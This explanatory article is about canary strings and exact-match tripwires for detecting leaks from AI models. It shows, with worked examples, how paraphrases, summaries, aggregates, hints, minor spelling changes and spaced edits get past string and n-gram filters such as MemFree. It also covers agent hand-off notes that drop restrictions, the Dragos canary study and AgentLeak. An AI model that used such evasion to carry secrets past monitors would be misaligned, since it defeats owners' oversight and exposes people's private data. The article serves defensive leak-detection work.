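# What exact-match tripwires miss when AI models paraphrase, summarize or infer secrets

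## What is an exact-match tripwire, and what does it catch well?

An exact-match tripwire is a check that raises an alarm when a listed string of characters turns up somewhere it should not. The owner of a confidential text either lists the secret itself, such as a password or account number, or plants a made-up string next to it, then searches whatever leaves the system for that string. Security teams use these checks to catch stolen files and leaked credentials. They also use them to monitor large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that read confidential documents and write new text about them.

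In AI work, this kind of planted text is called a canary. It is a unique artificial string or record that somebody puts into data to detect its reappearance or its effect on a model. Making Science Public's *Canaries all the way down* (2026) traces the metaphor to the caged birds that miners carried underground, which passed out when gases such as carbon monoxide built up. The canary trap is an older, related technique from espionage. Each suspect gets a slightly different version of the same document, and the version that later surfaces identifies the leaker.

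### From planted string to alarm

Take a company whose internal assistant, built on a language model, can read the personnel files. One fictitious record in those files goes like this:

> Joan Petrie, payroll officer, Leeds. Salary £61,400. Reduced hours since March because of kidney failure. Ref TW-8c41e07b5d92.

The reference at the end is the marker. It has no meaning, and nobody at the company needs it. A security engineer made it by adding twelve random hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) to a fixed prefix, which allows 16¹², or about 280 trillion, different markers. The engineer writes the marker into the record and keeps a private list of where each marker went. The same method works in a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation), a document, or the text a company uses to train a model.

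From then on, a program scans everything the assistant sends out, both its answers to users and its tool calls, which are the commands a model uses to send an email, query a database or open a web page. Scanning tool calls is at least as important as scanning answers, because a marker can leave the company inside a web address that no user ever looks at. When the program finds a match, it looks up the marker in the list so the engineer knows which record got out.

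Accidental matches are very unlikely. An unrelated string of twelve hexadecimal digits has a 1 in 280 trillion chance of matching the marker. Software logs are full of identifiers that look like this, but even a log with a billion of them would have only about a four in a million chance of producing a false match.

Suppose that over a week the assistant produces the five outputs below. The table compares a tripwire that searches for the marker with one that searches for the secret values, "61,400" and "kidney failure".

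| Output | What the assistant writes | Marker search | Value search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The record, word for word, with its reference | Alarm | Alarm |
| Copy without the marker | The same record, minus the reference | Nothing | Alarm |
| Paraphrase | "Petrie in Leeds payroll makes a bit over sixty-one thousand. She's part-time because her kidneys have stopped working." | Nothing | Nothing |
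| Department average | "The four payroll staff in Leeds earn £54,350 on average." | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hint | "Book Joan a hotel near a dialysis unit and keep her Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings free." | Nothing | Nothing |

Both copies are verbatim leaks, which reproduce the protected text, or a long run of it, word for word. The paraphrase is a semantic leak, which conveys the information in other wording. The average is an aggregate leak, which discloses facts about individuals through totals, averages or several answers combined. A colleague who knows that the other three earn £52,000 on average can work out Petrie's salary by subtraction. The hint allows attribute inference, because a reader can work out the illness from it although no sentence mentions one.

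The value search does better than the marker search here, but it takes more work to run because unrelated documents can contain the same values. A supplier's invoice is also for £61,400, and the company's health insurance leaflet mentions "kidney failure". Each match sets off an alarm that somebody has to investigate. The marker doesn't appear in unrelated documents, but searching for it works only if whoever copies the record also copies the marker.

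### Scoring a detector

Researchers grade leak detectors with measures such as recall, precision and false positive rate. Suppose the assistant wrote 1,000 outputs that week and the five in the table were the only leaks. Recall is the share of real leaks that a detector flags. The marker search flagged one of the five, so its recall is 20%. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are real leaks. The marker search's only flag was a real leak, so its precision is 100%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that a detector flags. The marker search flagged none of the 995 harmless outputs, so its rate is 0%.

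Some detectors give each output a score instead of a yes or a no, and for those the usual measure is AUC, the chance that a random leak scores above a random harmless output, with ties counting half. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being recall plotted against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold moves.) Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For a plain yes-or-no detector the AUC works out as

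(1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2,

so the marker search gets (1 + 0.2 − 0) / 2 = 0.6. A detector with flawless precision can thus sit close to a coin toss on AUC, and a reader who meets only one of the two figures will get the wrong idea of it.

Precision also depends on how rare leaks are, and exact matching can stay precise even when they are very rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs contain leaks. A detector that judges meaning, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, flags 90 leaks and 999 harmless outputs, so about 8% of its alarms are real. The marker search, at 20% recall, flags 20 leaks and nothing else. A small security team can investigate 20 alarms properly, but it will probably start skimming long before it has checked a thousand.

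### Matching a damaged marker

A literal search fails on trivial changes. If the model writes TW-8C41E07B5D92 in capitals, or puts a space between every two characters, the strings no longer match. Engineers therefore normalize both the tripwire string and the model's output. They convert everything to lower case, strip out spaces, hyphens and invisible characters, and search for what remains, in this case tw8c41e07b5d92.

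A user can also disguise the marker by asking the model to answer in Base64, a standard way of writing any data with 64 printable characters. The marker then comes out as VFctOGM0MWUwN2I1ZDky. A program that decodes anything resembling Base64 and searches the result will still find the marker. It must decode before converting to lower case, because Base64 treats capital and small letters as different characters. A program that decodes only once will miss the marker if the user asks for Base64 of Base64.

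Normalization doesn't help when the model drops or mistypes a digit of the marker. To catch these errors, the program needs a second stage, fuzzy matching by edit distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The program checks each stretch of the output and raises an alarm if any is within, say, two edits of the marker.

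This tolerance makes false matches more likely. Counting substitutions alone, 15,031 strings of twelve hexadecimal digits lie within two changes of the marker: the marker itself, 180 strings with one digit changed and 14,850 with two. The chance of a false match in the log of a billion identifiers therefore rises from four in a million to about one in twenty. A twenty-digit marker makes that chance negligible again, so it is sensible to generate long markers from the start. These measures only help detect altered spellings of the marker, so they can't catch the paraphrase of Petrie's record, which doesn't contain it.

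Anyone who sets a threshold like "two edits" should also measure how often it fires on harmless text, which requires text known not to contain the canary. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) includes such text. The benchmark tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently when only the name changes. It has 48 published profiles and 36 that are withheld so that no model can train on them. The team put a rare token in every withheld profile and deliberately left it out of the published ones, which serve as the clean text for counting false alarms. The paper also gives a threshold for its detection statistic and a bound on how often the token could occur by chance.

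For a rare enough string, a bound on chance matches calculated from its length is probably better evidence of a low false positive rate than any control sample of 48. The published profiles are only 40 to 75 words long, and if each one is a single trial, even zero false alarms in 48 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false positive rate of about 6%.

Morla and colleagues also publish the token in their code repository, so a model trained on a copy of the repository could reproduce it and raise the same alarm even if its developers never had a withheld profile. The token seems unlikely to appear in the benchmark's ordinary results, which contain only yes-or-no answers and a number. Someone would have to get the model to write free text before searching for the token.

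### Secrets in training data and secrets in context

AgentFairBench's token guards against a model having trained on the withheld profiles. Petrie's record, by contrast, enters the model's context when the assistant opens the personnel file. Context is the text that the model works from while it writes an answer. Language models copy easily from context, and a marker that they copy will usually arrive intact. The engineer can even issue a new marker for every session, so that an alarm identifies the session, the user and the minute.

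Training preserves exact text much less reliably than context does. It adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers it uses to predict text, and a string that occurred once among trillions of words may change them too little for the model ever to reproduce it. A model can therefore learn something from a profile in training and still be unable to produce the token. The investigator must also find a prompt that brings the token out, and has no session log showing when the text went in. (Researchers can instead measure the probability the model assigns to a canary.) So searching outputs is a fairly good test for copying from context but a poor one for what a model absorbed in training, even when the string is the same.

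### Keys, passwords and the Dragos study

Exact matching works best for passwords and access keys. A key with one wrong character doesn't work, so a thief who wants to use it must submit it unchanged, and whoever runs the system that checks it can identify which key it is.

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) gives a small example from a set of honeypots, decoy servers meant to attract attackers. Over six days, six rented machines stole 53 canary credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and tried to use them to access an AI model within ten seconds of each theft.

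HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, tested the AI industry's supply chain in a similar way. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported that he seeded two million AI prompts with canaries and found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen, and some providers had ignored customers' privacy settings.

The prompts went out between July and November 2026. Many AI applications send each request to a router, such as OpenRouter, which passes it to one of many companies that run models, and the request may go through further middlemen. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists the planted secrets as AWS keys tied to an empty account, passwords for remote login, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories. Each secret was sent only once, in one prompt to one provider,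 and Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could tie each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

Moore's team put its tripwire in an unusual place, checking for stolen keys where they would be used rather than in what the models wrote. A stolen key works only if it is entered verbatim, so it did not matter what happened to the rest of the prompt before then.

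The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent them to one provider during a few short windows in late October, and the attackers took every request sent in those windows. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems, but KBY Technologies points out that nobody has confirmed this. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were flagged Zero Data Retention, which is supposed to mean that the provider does not store the prompt. Constantin (2026) writes in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the attackers used the bait keys in tens of thousands of calls to AWS, and that none of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them.

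Dragos has not named the three providers, so outsiders cannot check each of its attributions. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) offers some corroboration. It announces that OpenRouter dropped three providers, though neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether they are the same three. OpenRouter also withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's access point for one model), partly as a precaution. The announcement links to notices from three companies, including one from Together about leaked prompts from June and July.

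The web addresses are weaker evidence than the keys, because plenty of harmless software opens links, while hardly anyone has an innocent reason to log in with a stranger's AWS key. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name fetched the planted addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as no data collection or Zero Data Retention. Some of this fetching was clearly automated. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes scrapers that returned on a schedule for planted links two or three days after a request. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), from the anoni.net community, relays the Chinese lab MiniMax's public explanation of its own conduct. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened a portion, and that it found no disclosure of prompts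 or answers to third parties in the requests it checked. If that is accurate, an opened link shows that a system extracted the address from a prompt it should not have been mining, but not whether anyone read the rest of the prompt.

In an episode that looks worse, someone posted the link from a Dragos prompt in a chat on the workplace app Feishu 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so somebody must have stored part of the prompt for more than three weeks. KBY Technologies concludes that whoever shared the link had a stored copy of the full prompt. That goes a little too far, because a log that kept only web addresses, like the one MiniMax describes, would also have contained the full link.

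The three breaches came to light because somebody tried the stolen bait, so three is a minimum. A thief who copied the same traffic for its source code and business plans but did not use the keys would not appear in Moore's logs. Neither would an employee who had a model summarize customers' prompts, or a provider that stripped out keys and links and trained a model on the rest. The study is very good evidence about the theft of credentials. All it shows about the confidential prose around them is that whoever took a whole request had that too.

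### Finding out which scraper feeds which chatbot

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built something closer to the espionage version. Chatbots answer many questions with material from the web, which programs called scrapers collect for them. A website owner who wants to keep these scrapers out must first identify them, but companies don't fully disclose which scrapers they use, and scrapers can pose as ordinary browsers.

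The team set up 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site's text had ten blanks, which a server filled differently for every visitor, so one scraper might read that Alice comes from New York and another that she comes from Los Angeles. The team identified each visitor by the combination of the name its program gave when requesting a page and the network it came from, and counted 4,042 visitors. After two months, the team asked 18 commercial chatbots about the sites and searched the answers for the planted details. If a chatbot answered that Alice comes from Los Angeles, its material had presumably come through the second scraper.

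These canaries are ordinary words, names and numbers, which a chatbot will readily repeat, but unlike a long random string, they can easily match by accident. Seiden and colleagues found that "Port" matched inside "West Port", and that a chatbot that mentions 2024 as its knowledge cutoff matches a site whose planted number is 2024. A chatbot may also make up a detail. The smallest pool of planted values had 4,761 entries, and an average site had 592 visitors, so an invented value that falls in that pool will match some visitor's token about one time in eight. The team therefore ignored any scraper linked to only one token from one website. They estimate the chance of an accidental match with a particular scraper at roughly one in a thousand for one token and one in a million for two.

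The method worked with that rule. Chatbots often relayed content that the sites had shown only to search engines' scrapers. Every token given to Google's scraper had gone to Google's network, so an impostor is unlikely. Many chatbots' scrapers presented themselves as regular browsers. Taking a site offline, or using its robots.txt file to ask scrapers to stay away, did little once a search engine had indexed the content.

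To make the answers suitable for a string search, the experiment's prompts included a question about each planted detail and instructions for writing dates and phone numbers. A leak monitor doesn't have this advantage. Even with these prompts, chatbots sometimes rounded a planted number, and the search could not count the rounded figure even though it had come from the websites. The team discarded all numerical matches to be safe.

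The map also misses a scraper if the chatbot retells a page and leaves out the ten details. A page cut off halfway is less of a problem, because the team spread the blanks over the whole text. Seiden and colleagues considered watermarking the text but decided that it would complicate detection needlessly. That seems right for their purpose, since missing a scraper leaves the map incomplete but doesn't lead them to accuse anyone wrongly. A miss is more serious for a company guarding Petrie's record, because the retold page is itself the leak.

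## How do paraphrases and summaries get past exact matching?

In 2022, the model behind GitHub's coding assistant Copilot could reproduce some of the GitHub code it was trained on, so Copilot had an optional filter that blocked any suggestion overlapping with a training example for about 150 characters. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested whether this kind of filter stops a model from giving out what it has memorized. GitHub had published neither the filter nor the training data, so the team built a stricter filter, MemFree decoding, and ran it on models whose training data anyone can download.

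### MemFree decoding

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running the model picks one. Before the program emits that token, MemFree checks whether the token and the nine before it form a 10-gram (a run of ten consecutive tokens) that is in an index of the training data. If they do, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the program picks a different one, so the model can never complete a 10-gram that is in the index.

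The training data, a collection called the Pile, holds about 800 gigabytes of text, which is far too much to search before every token. Ippolito and colleagues instead used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a 10-gram, the program converts it into several positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To look up a 10-gram, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the 10-gram was never stored. If they are all 1, it probably was, though other entries may have set the same bits. The filter therefore never misses a stored 10-gram, but it occasionally blocks one that was not stored.

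The guarantee covers only what the filter contains. To save space, the team left out 10-grams that occur only once, which cut the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6, and the filter in their main experiments held only those that occur at least ten times. That makes sense for studying memorization, because models mostly memorize text they have seen repeatedly. A company protecting Joan Petrie's personnel record would need to include 10-grams that occur only once, since her record probably occurs once.

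The team gave GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and compared the next 50 tokens they generated with the original. MemFree made the outputs much less similar to the original wherever the model would otherwise have reproduced it. Some outputs were still close copies, because when MemFree blocked the exact token, the model misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and", and then continued the memorized passage. Many of these copies were lists of numbers.

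A model can get past an exact-match filter without any intent to evade it. A model that has memorized a passage assigns high probability to each next token in it. When MemFree blocks one of those tokens, the next most likely token is often a variant spelling of the same word. The text still nearly matches the memorized passage, so the model's top prediction for the following token is still the memorized one.

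### Ten changes in a hundred tokens

Suppose a tripwire raises an alarm when an output shares any 10-gram (a run of ten consecutive tokens) with a confidential text of 100 tokens. If the output copies the text but changes every tenth token, all 91 of the text's 10-grams contain a changed token, so the tripwire raises no alarm even though 90% of the text is intact. Ten changes is the minimum, because the text divides into ten separate blocks of ten tokens and each block needs at least one change. In general, a text of L tokens needs L/n changes, rounded down, to leave no shared n-gram.

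The changes have to fall in the right places. Ten changes at random positions would leave about 30 of the 91 runs intact on average, so careless rewording would almost certainly set off the alarm. MemFree, however, places the changes where they best help the leak avoid detection. It lets nine memorized tokens through and blocks the tenth. The next nine runs all contain the altered token, so MemFree doesn't intervene again until the twentieth. In the worst case, it changes only one token in ten and lets the rest of the memorized text through.

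A search for shorter runs is harder to evade. With 5-grams, the same text would need 20 changes. But short runs are often common phrases, and Ippolito and colleagues note that even a ten-token search catches some of these. A long-run search also misses short secrets. "She earns £61,400" reveals Petrie's exact salary but shares only a token or two with her record, so the owner has to list that value separately.

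To count near copies, Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 developed to compare machine translations with human ones. They counted a passage as approximately memorized if the model's continuation scored above 0.75 against the original. In the 100-token example, the altered text shares 90 of its 100 single tokens with the original, 80 of its 99 pairs, 70 of its 98 triples and 60 of its 97 runs of four. Standard BLEU takes the geometric mean of those four shares, which is 0.753. So a passage can have roughly one evenly spaced change in every ten tokens and still count as approximately memorized.

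With this definition and no filter running, the team found up to twice as much memorized text as an exact comparison had, though the gap was usually smaller. They caution that they picked 0.75 by looking at examples, and that it may count too many passages or too few. A human reader might not consider every passage above that threshold a copy, and a filter using it could block a lot of harmless text. Because BLEU still measures wording, the paraphrase of Petrie's record, which turned "£61,400" into "a bit over sixty-one thousand", would score close to zero.

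GitHub's filter failed in much the same way. It blocked a famous public function when the prompt began the function in its original form. When the prompt began it in a different style, Copilot continued in that style and produced the memorized code with superficial changes, which the filter did not block. Even without such prompts, Copilot's output got past the filter when it differed from the original in capitalization or spacing, or contained small mistakes. These results describe Copilot as it was in 2022.

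### Near copies in newer models

Much of the newer evidence comes from work on copyright. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that training commercial models on copyrighted books has made memorization a legal question as well as a technical one. The measurements in this work are useful for leak detection, and the most careful one is by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*.

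The usual test for memorization gives a model the start of a training passage, takes the most likely token at every step, and checks whether the result matches the original exactly. But chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the exact passage one time and a near copy the next. Cooper and colleagues wanted to know the total probability of getting either. They gave the model 50 tokens and considered every 50-token continuation within five token edits of the original, which is again one change in ten. They counted a passage as extractable if those continuations together had a probability of at least one in a thousand.

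Over a trillion continuations differ from the original by two replacements or fewer, which is too many for any computer to check. Nearly all of them are absurd, and the model would almost never write them. Cooper and colleagues therefore used beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates. At each step, their program extends 20 partial continuations with the model's 40 likeliest next tokens and keeps the best 20. At the last step, it keeps all 800, calculates the exact probability of each, and adds up those within five edits of the original. The search may have discarded some near copies, so the sum is a lower bound on their total probability.

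For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact text and at least a 71.6% chance of writing a version within five edits of it. An exact search would catch about one in five of those copies.

Of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the usual exact test found 0.61% extractable. Allowing for randomness in the model's output raised this to 1.42%, and also counting near copies raised it to 2.57%. The exact test found fewer than a quarter as many passages as the broadest test. Wikipedia passages from after the model's training cutoff scored close to zero, so these results did not come just from the model guessing ordinary prose.

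The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could reproduce 4,324 passages of *Gatsby*, and 1,606 of these qualified only as near copies. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact passage had a probability of zero, because at some step the correct token was not among the 40 from which the program could choose. An exact search would never flag those passages, however many times the prompt was repeated, even though the model kept producing near copies. The smallest Llama 2 had only 76 passages that qualified solely as near copies, so in this family exact matching missed more passages as model size increased.

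Most of the edits were trivial, such as a stray space after a dash, a comma or a variant spelling. Normalization removes differences in spacing and punctuation, and fuzzy matching should catch most of the others. An owner who has the original text and the compute for an approximate search can therefore find much of what exact matching missed here without a detector that compares meaning.

### Copied plots and characters

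Fuzzy matching won't find a story that somebody retells in new sentences. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested models for both literal and non-literal copying of novels. For literal copying, they gave a model 200 words from a novel and checked whether the next 50 words it wrote were nearly identical to the author's. For non-literal copying, they gave it the opening of a story based on an event in a novel, asked for an original story, and compared the result with a list of the novel's main events and characters. They counted a story as copied if the overlap passed a threshold of five events or three characters.

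Llama 3 70B copied literally in 10.5% of trials, and the MemFree filter cut this to 0.6%. The filter had little effect on the copying of events (6.9% to 7.2%) or characters (15.6% to 15.5%). A developer who checked only the wording would have concluded that the filter had nearly solved the problem.

A model can also copy less wording than its predecessor but more content. Between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, literal copying fell from 2.0% to 0.4%, while event copying rose from 1.5% to 3.4% and character copying from 1.4% to 4.5%. But the version of Llama 3 70B that Meta trained to follow instructions did less of all three kinds of copying than the base model.

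The event figures are rough because the automatic detector's precision was only 0.68 when people checked it, so about a third of the events it reported were not in the stories. The comparison between stories with and without MemFree is more reliable than the rates themselves, since the same detector scored both. A model may also have learned a famous plot from reviews and study guides rather than from the book. This objection is fair for novels but weaker for a company's unpublished plans, which have no reviews or study guides to learn from.

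Chen and colleagues found the copied characters by searching for their names, which is exact matching. The names were distinctive and necessary to the stories, so they remained even when every sentence around them changed. For the same reason, a company can usefully put a secret project's code name on its watch list. The list will catch summaries that include the code name, but not those that use only "the acquisition".

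Newer methods for suppressing memorized text still mainly target its wording. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) adjust a model's internal signals where it seems to be reciting, mainly to suppress word-for-word reproduction. According to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), most research on memorization also relies on runs of shared words or on similarity scores that are poor at detecting borrowed structure and style.

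### Summaries that lose the restriction

Summaries routinely change the wording and leave things out. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied what gets lost when one AI agent reads a conversation and writes a short hand-off note, and the next agent works from the note without seeing the conversation.

The team wrote 36 short scenarios from seven fields, including scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each includes facts the next agent needs, a sensitive detail it doesn't need, and restrictions on what may be passed on. In one, a person is unavailable because of an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and the conversation includes an instruction to leave the appointment out of the final note. With five note formats and four routes to the next agent, the scenarios give 720 combinations, and the team ran 180 of them on each of three models. They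 then ran all 36 scenarios again with limits of 40 and 25 words.

A language model scored how well each item survived, from 1 for intact to 0 for absent. Without word limits, restrictions averaged 0.95 for GPT-5-mini, 0.88 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 0.92 for Qwen3-32B. With a 25-word limit, they fell to 0.69, 0.58 and 0.56. The facts that the next agent needed stayed at 0.97 or above throughout. Under the 25-word limit, between 25% and 39% of the restrictions disappeared completely, but none of the needed facts did. The average conversation was only 29 words long, so the limit didn't force the models to cut much.

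The pattern also held when the team repeated the measurement on 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset by other researchers. In the shortest free-form notes, the restrictions scored 0.28 and the needed facts scored 0.95.

But the needed facts are harmless, so their survival does not show that the sensitive details survived too. In a separate, more direct check, one of the researchers read 40 notes that models had written from prompts that didn't mention privacy. Nearly all of the notes included the sensitive fact, and only three added any caution about it.

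Wang and colleagues did not plant canaries, but their results suggest that a marker may not stay with the secret. A model that drops "do not include this in the report" to save words will presumably also drop "Ref TW-8c41e07b5d92", which is even less useful to the next agent.

The team wrote notes that all contained the sensitive detail and varied only the restriction. The next agent answered four kinds of request in each of 12 scenarios, for a total of 48 outputs per model and level. The table shows how many of the 48 leaked according to exact matching and according to an LLM judge, which also counts paraphrases and hints about the secret's category.

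| Restriction in the note | GPT-5-mini (exact / judge) | DeepSeek-R1-32B (exact / judge) | Qwen3-32B (exact / judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 / 48 | 38 / 47 | 35 / 48 |
| Vague ("use discretion") | 35 / 44 | 24 / 36 | 18 / 31 |
| Polite request not to disclose | 6 / 10 | 5 / 6 | 2 / 1 |
| Statement that the detail is confidential | 2 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Order not to disclose | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |

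A vague caution did little, while a polite but specific request prevented most of the leaks. The judge counted 291 leaks in the 720 outputs, about a third more than the 219 that exact matching counted. The team's list included known alternative wordings of each secret, which they had collected by reading 144 GPT-5-mini outputs from an earlier experiment with similar tasks. Few companies will do that for every record, so exact matching would usually miss more leaks than it did here.

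These leak rates are also higher than an ordinary relay would produce, because the team put the sensitive detail into every note. When models wrote the notes themselves, under various formats and instructions, exact matching detected leaks in 58 of 288 outputs for GPT-5-mini and 42 of 288 for DeepSeek. A later note can also drop both the restriction and the secret, and then nothing leaks. A monitor on the final answer would miss a secret in the notes. In AgentLeak, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, violations often occurred in such internal messages.

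### What redaction leaves behind

Wang and colleagues tested deleting the secret from the note before the next agent reads it. They had a program remove every listed phrase and alternative wording from the notes the models had written, then ran the 288 requests again on GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. Exact leaks fell from 58 to zero on GPT-5-mini and from 42 to zero on DeepSeek, and the agents still did their tasks.

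The LLM judge flagged 31 of the 288 outputs for GPT-5-mini and 39 for DeepSeek. One output left out the phrase "lost their job" but warned against sharing "employment status or related details". Another omitted a medical condition but called the request health-related and mentioned correspondence with a provider. Neither output contains the protected phrase, but a colleague who reads it still learns that the person has something to hide about their job or health, and can probably guess much of it.

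Whether that counts as a leak is a matter of judgment. Two colleagues from outside the author team each read 130 of the outputs. Both flagged the same 10, and they disagreed on 27 more. They agreed on about 80% of the outputs, but most of those were outputs that neither thought leaked anything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.39, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the outputs that neither reader flagged are clean, between 10 and 37 of the 130 outputs contained leaks, or 8% to 28%.

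Wang and colleagues nevertheless trust the human readings more than the judge. They had set the judge's threshold on outputs from an earlier experiment without redaction, where its verdicts matched human labels well. Redacted notes produce different outputs, full of phrases like "health-related" and "personal circumstances". The judge tended to flag such phrases whether or not they gave anything away, while a person can consider what a reader would learn from them. They also checked the riskiest outputs themselves and found leaks in 5 of 40 for GPT-5-mini and 14 of 48 for DeepSeek. Those rates don't represent the whole set, because only the riskiest outputs were checked.

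I would not put much weight on any single percentage here, but every method that looked at meaning found leaks in outputs where exact matching found none. The exact-match count was almost guaranteed to fall to zero because the redaction program and the leak detector used the same kind of phrase list. A company that redacts and audits with the same list will always get a good audit result, even if paraphrased secrets remain.

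### Audience allowlists

Wang and colleagues also tried attaching the restriction to each fact in the note as an allowlist, a software-readable field naming the audiences that may see the fact. The allowlist for a meeting time might include the coordinator and the project team, while the one for the lawyer's appointment is empty. They instructed the next agent to mention a fact only if the audience for its answer is on that fact's allowlist.

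With correct lists, GPT-5-mini leaked in none of 48 outputs and Qwen leaked in four. DeepSeek leaked in no outputs in one run and in one output in another. The team then damaged the lists in several ways and counted leaks again.

| What the note contained | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct allowlist | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Allowlist with too broad a scope | 10 | 4 | 15 |
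| Misspelled field name | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| Inconsistent format | 40 | 22 | 33 |
| Permissions reversed | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| No restriction | 43 | 39 | 36 |
| Explicit restriction in plain words | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An allowlist with its permissions reversed was about as bad as no restriction. Occasional mistakes did less damage. With 5% of the audiences mislabeled, GPT-5-mini leaked twice and DeepSeek three times in 48 outputs. With 30% mislabeled, they leaked 11 and 15 times. The agents also became less useful as errors increased, because some mistakes hid facts they needed.

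The researchers wrote the correct lists by hand from invented scenarios, so the experiment leaves out the hardest part, getting software to work out from a real conversation who may know what. An explicit sentence in plain words did just as well as the allowlist in this experiment. The advantage of a separate field is that a program can check that it is still there after each hand-off, which is difficult with a sentence that a model may rephrase or drop.

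The near-zero counts also come from exact matching, the same measure on which redaction scored zero, so they don't rule out paraphrased leaks. A safer design would have a program read the allowlist and delete the forbidden facts before the next agent sees the note. That agent couldn't paraphrase facts it never received, although it might still infer them. In an earlier test, notes without the sensitive detail led to no leaks in 48 outputs for either GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek.

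### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the confidential emails

This kind of control failed in early 2026 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant separate from GitHub's coding tool. John's *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026) reports that Microsoft acknowledged in February that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarize emails labeled confidential. Companies' data loss prevention policies, which specify the content software may not process, should have blocked the summaries. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of February 3, which traces the problem to emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on January 21.

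Microsoft has since fixed the error. The emails were in the users' own folders, and the company says nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see (TahawulTech, *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails*). The reports confirm that a safeguard failed, but they don't describe a leak to outsiders.

The policy was sensible because it acts on an email's label before Copilot writes anything, so the wording of the summary doesn't matter. Once the software had skipped that check, searching the output for the word "confidential" would have been a poor backup, because the label is attached to the email and may not appear in a summary. A user could then have pasted the summary into a message to someone else without noticing that it came from a restricted source.

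Microsoft has extended a feature that addresses part of this problem. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) describes how, since July 1, 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates have inherited the highest sensitivity label among their sources. In Kusenberg's demonstration, Copilot turned a highly confidential conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report, which received the "Highly Confidential" label without his selecting it. The label is based on the report's sources, so it does not depend on the report's wording. However, the label is attached to the file, so a sentence that somebody retypes into a chat window does not carry it.

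## How large is the measured gap between verbatim and semantic leakage?

Published estimates of how many leaks an exact search misses range from 12% to 92%. Both figures come from 2026 experiments that each checked their outputs both for matching strings and for meaning. The teams searched for different things and gave the models different tasks, so neither figure is a general miss rate for exact matching.

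### A canary search that found 8% of leaks

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 invented office scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, and the agents need only three of them. An agent that books a medical appointment needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis, so passing on the diagnosis counts as a leak. Half the scenarios also include an attack, such as a malicious instruction in a web page. The study ran the scenarios on five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected 4,979 traces. Each trace records one run, including the messages that agents sent each other.

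The made-up values in the private fields are canaries, fakes in a standard format (such as credit card numbers with a valid checksum), or facts in ordinary language (such as a diagnosis). The detector searches for the canaries, then for standard formats, and finally has an LLM judge score the passage. The judge is a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and the team set its alarm threshold at 0.72. It doesn't see the private values, so it has to recognize a disclosure from the passage alone.

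The team compared the tiers on 1,000 labeled segments of traces.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
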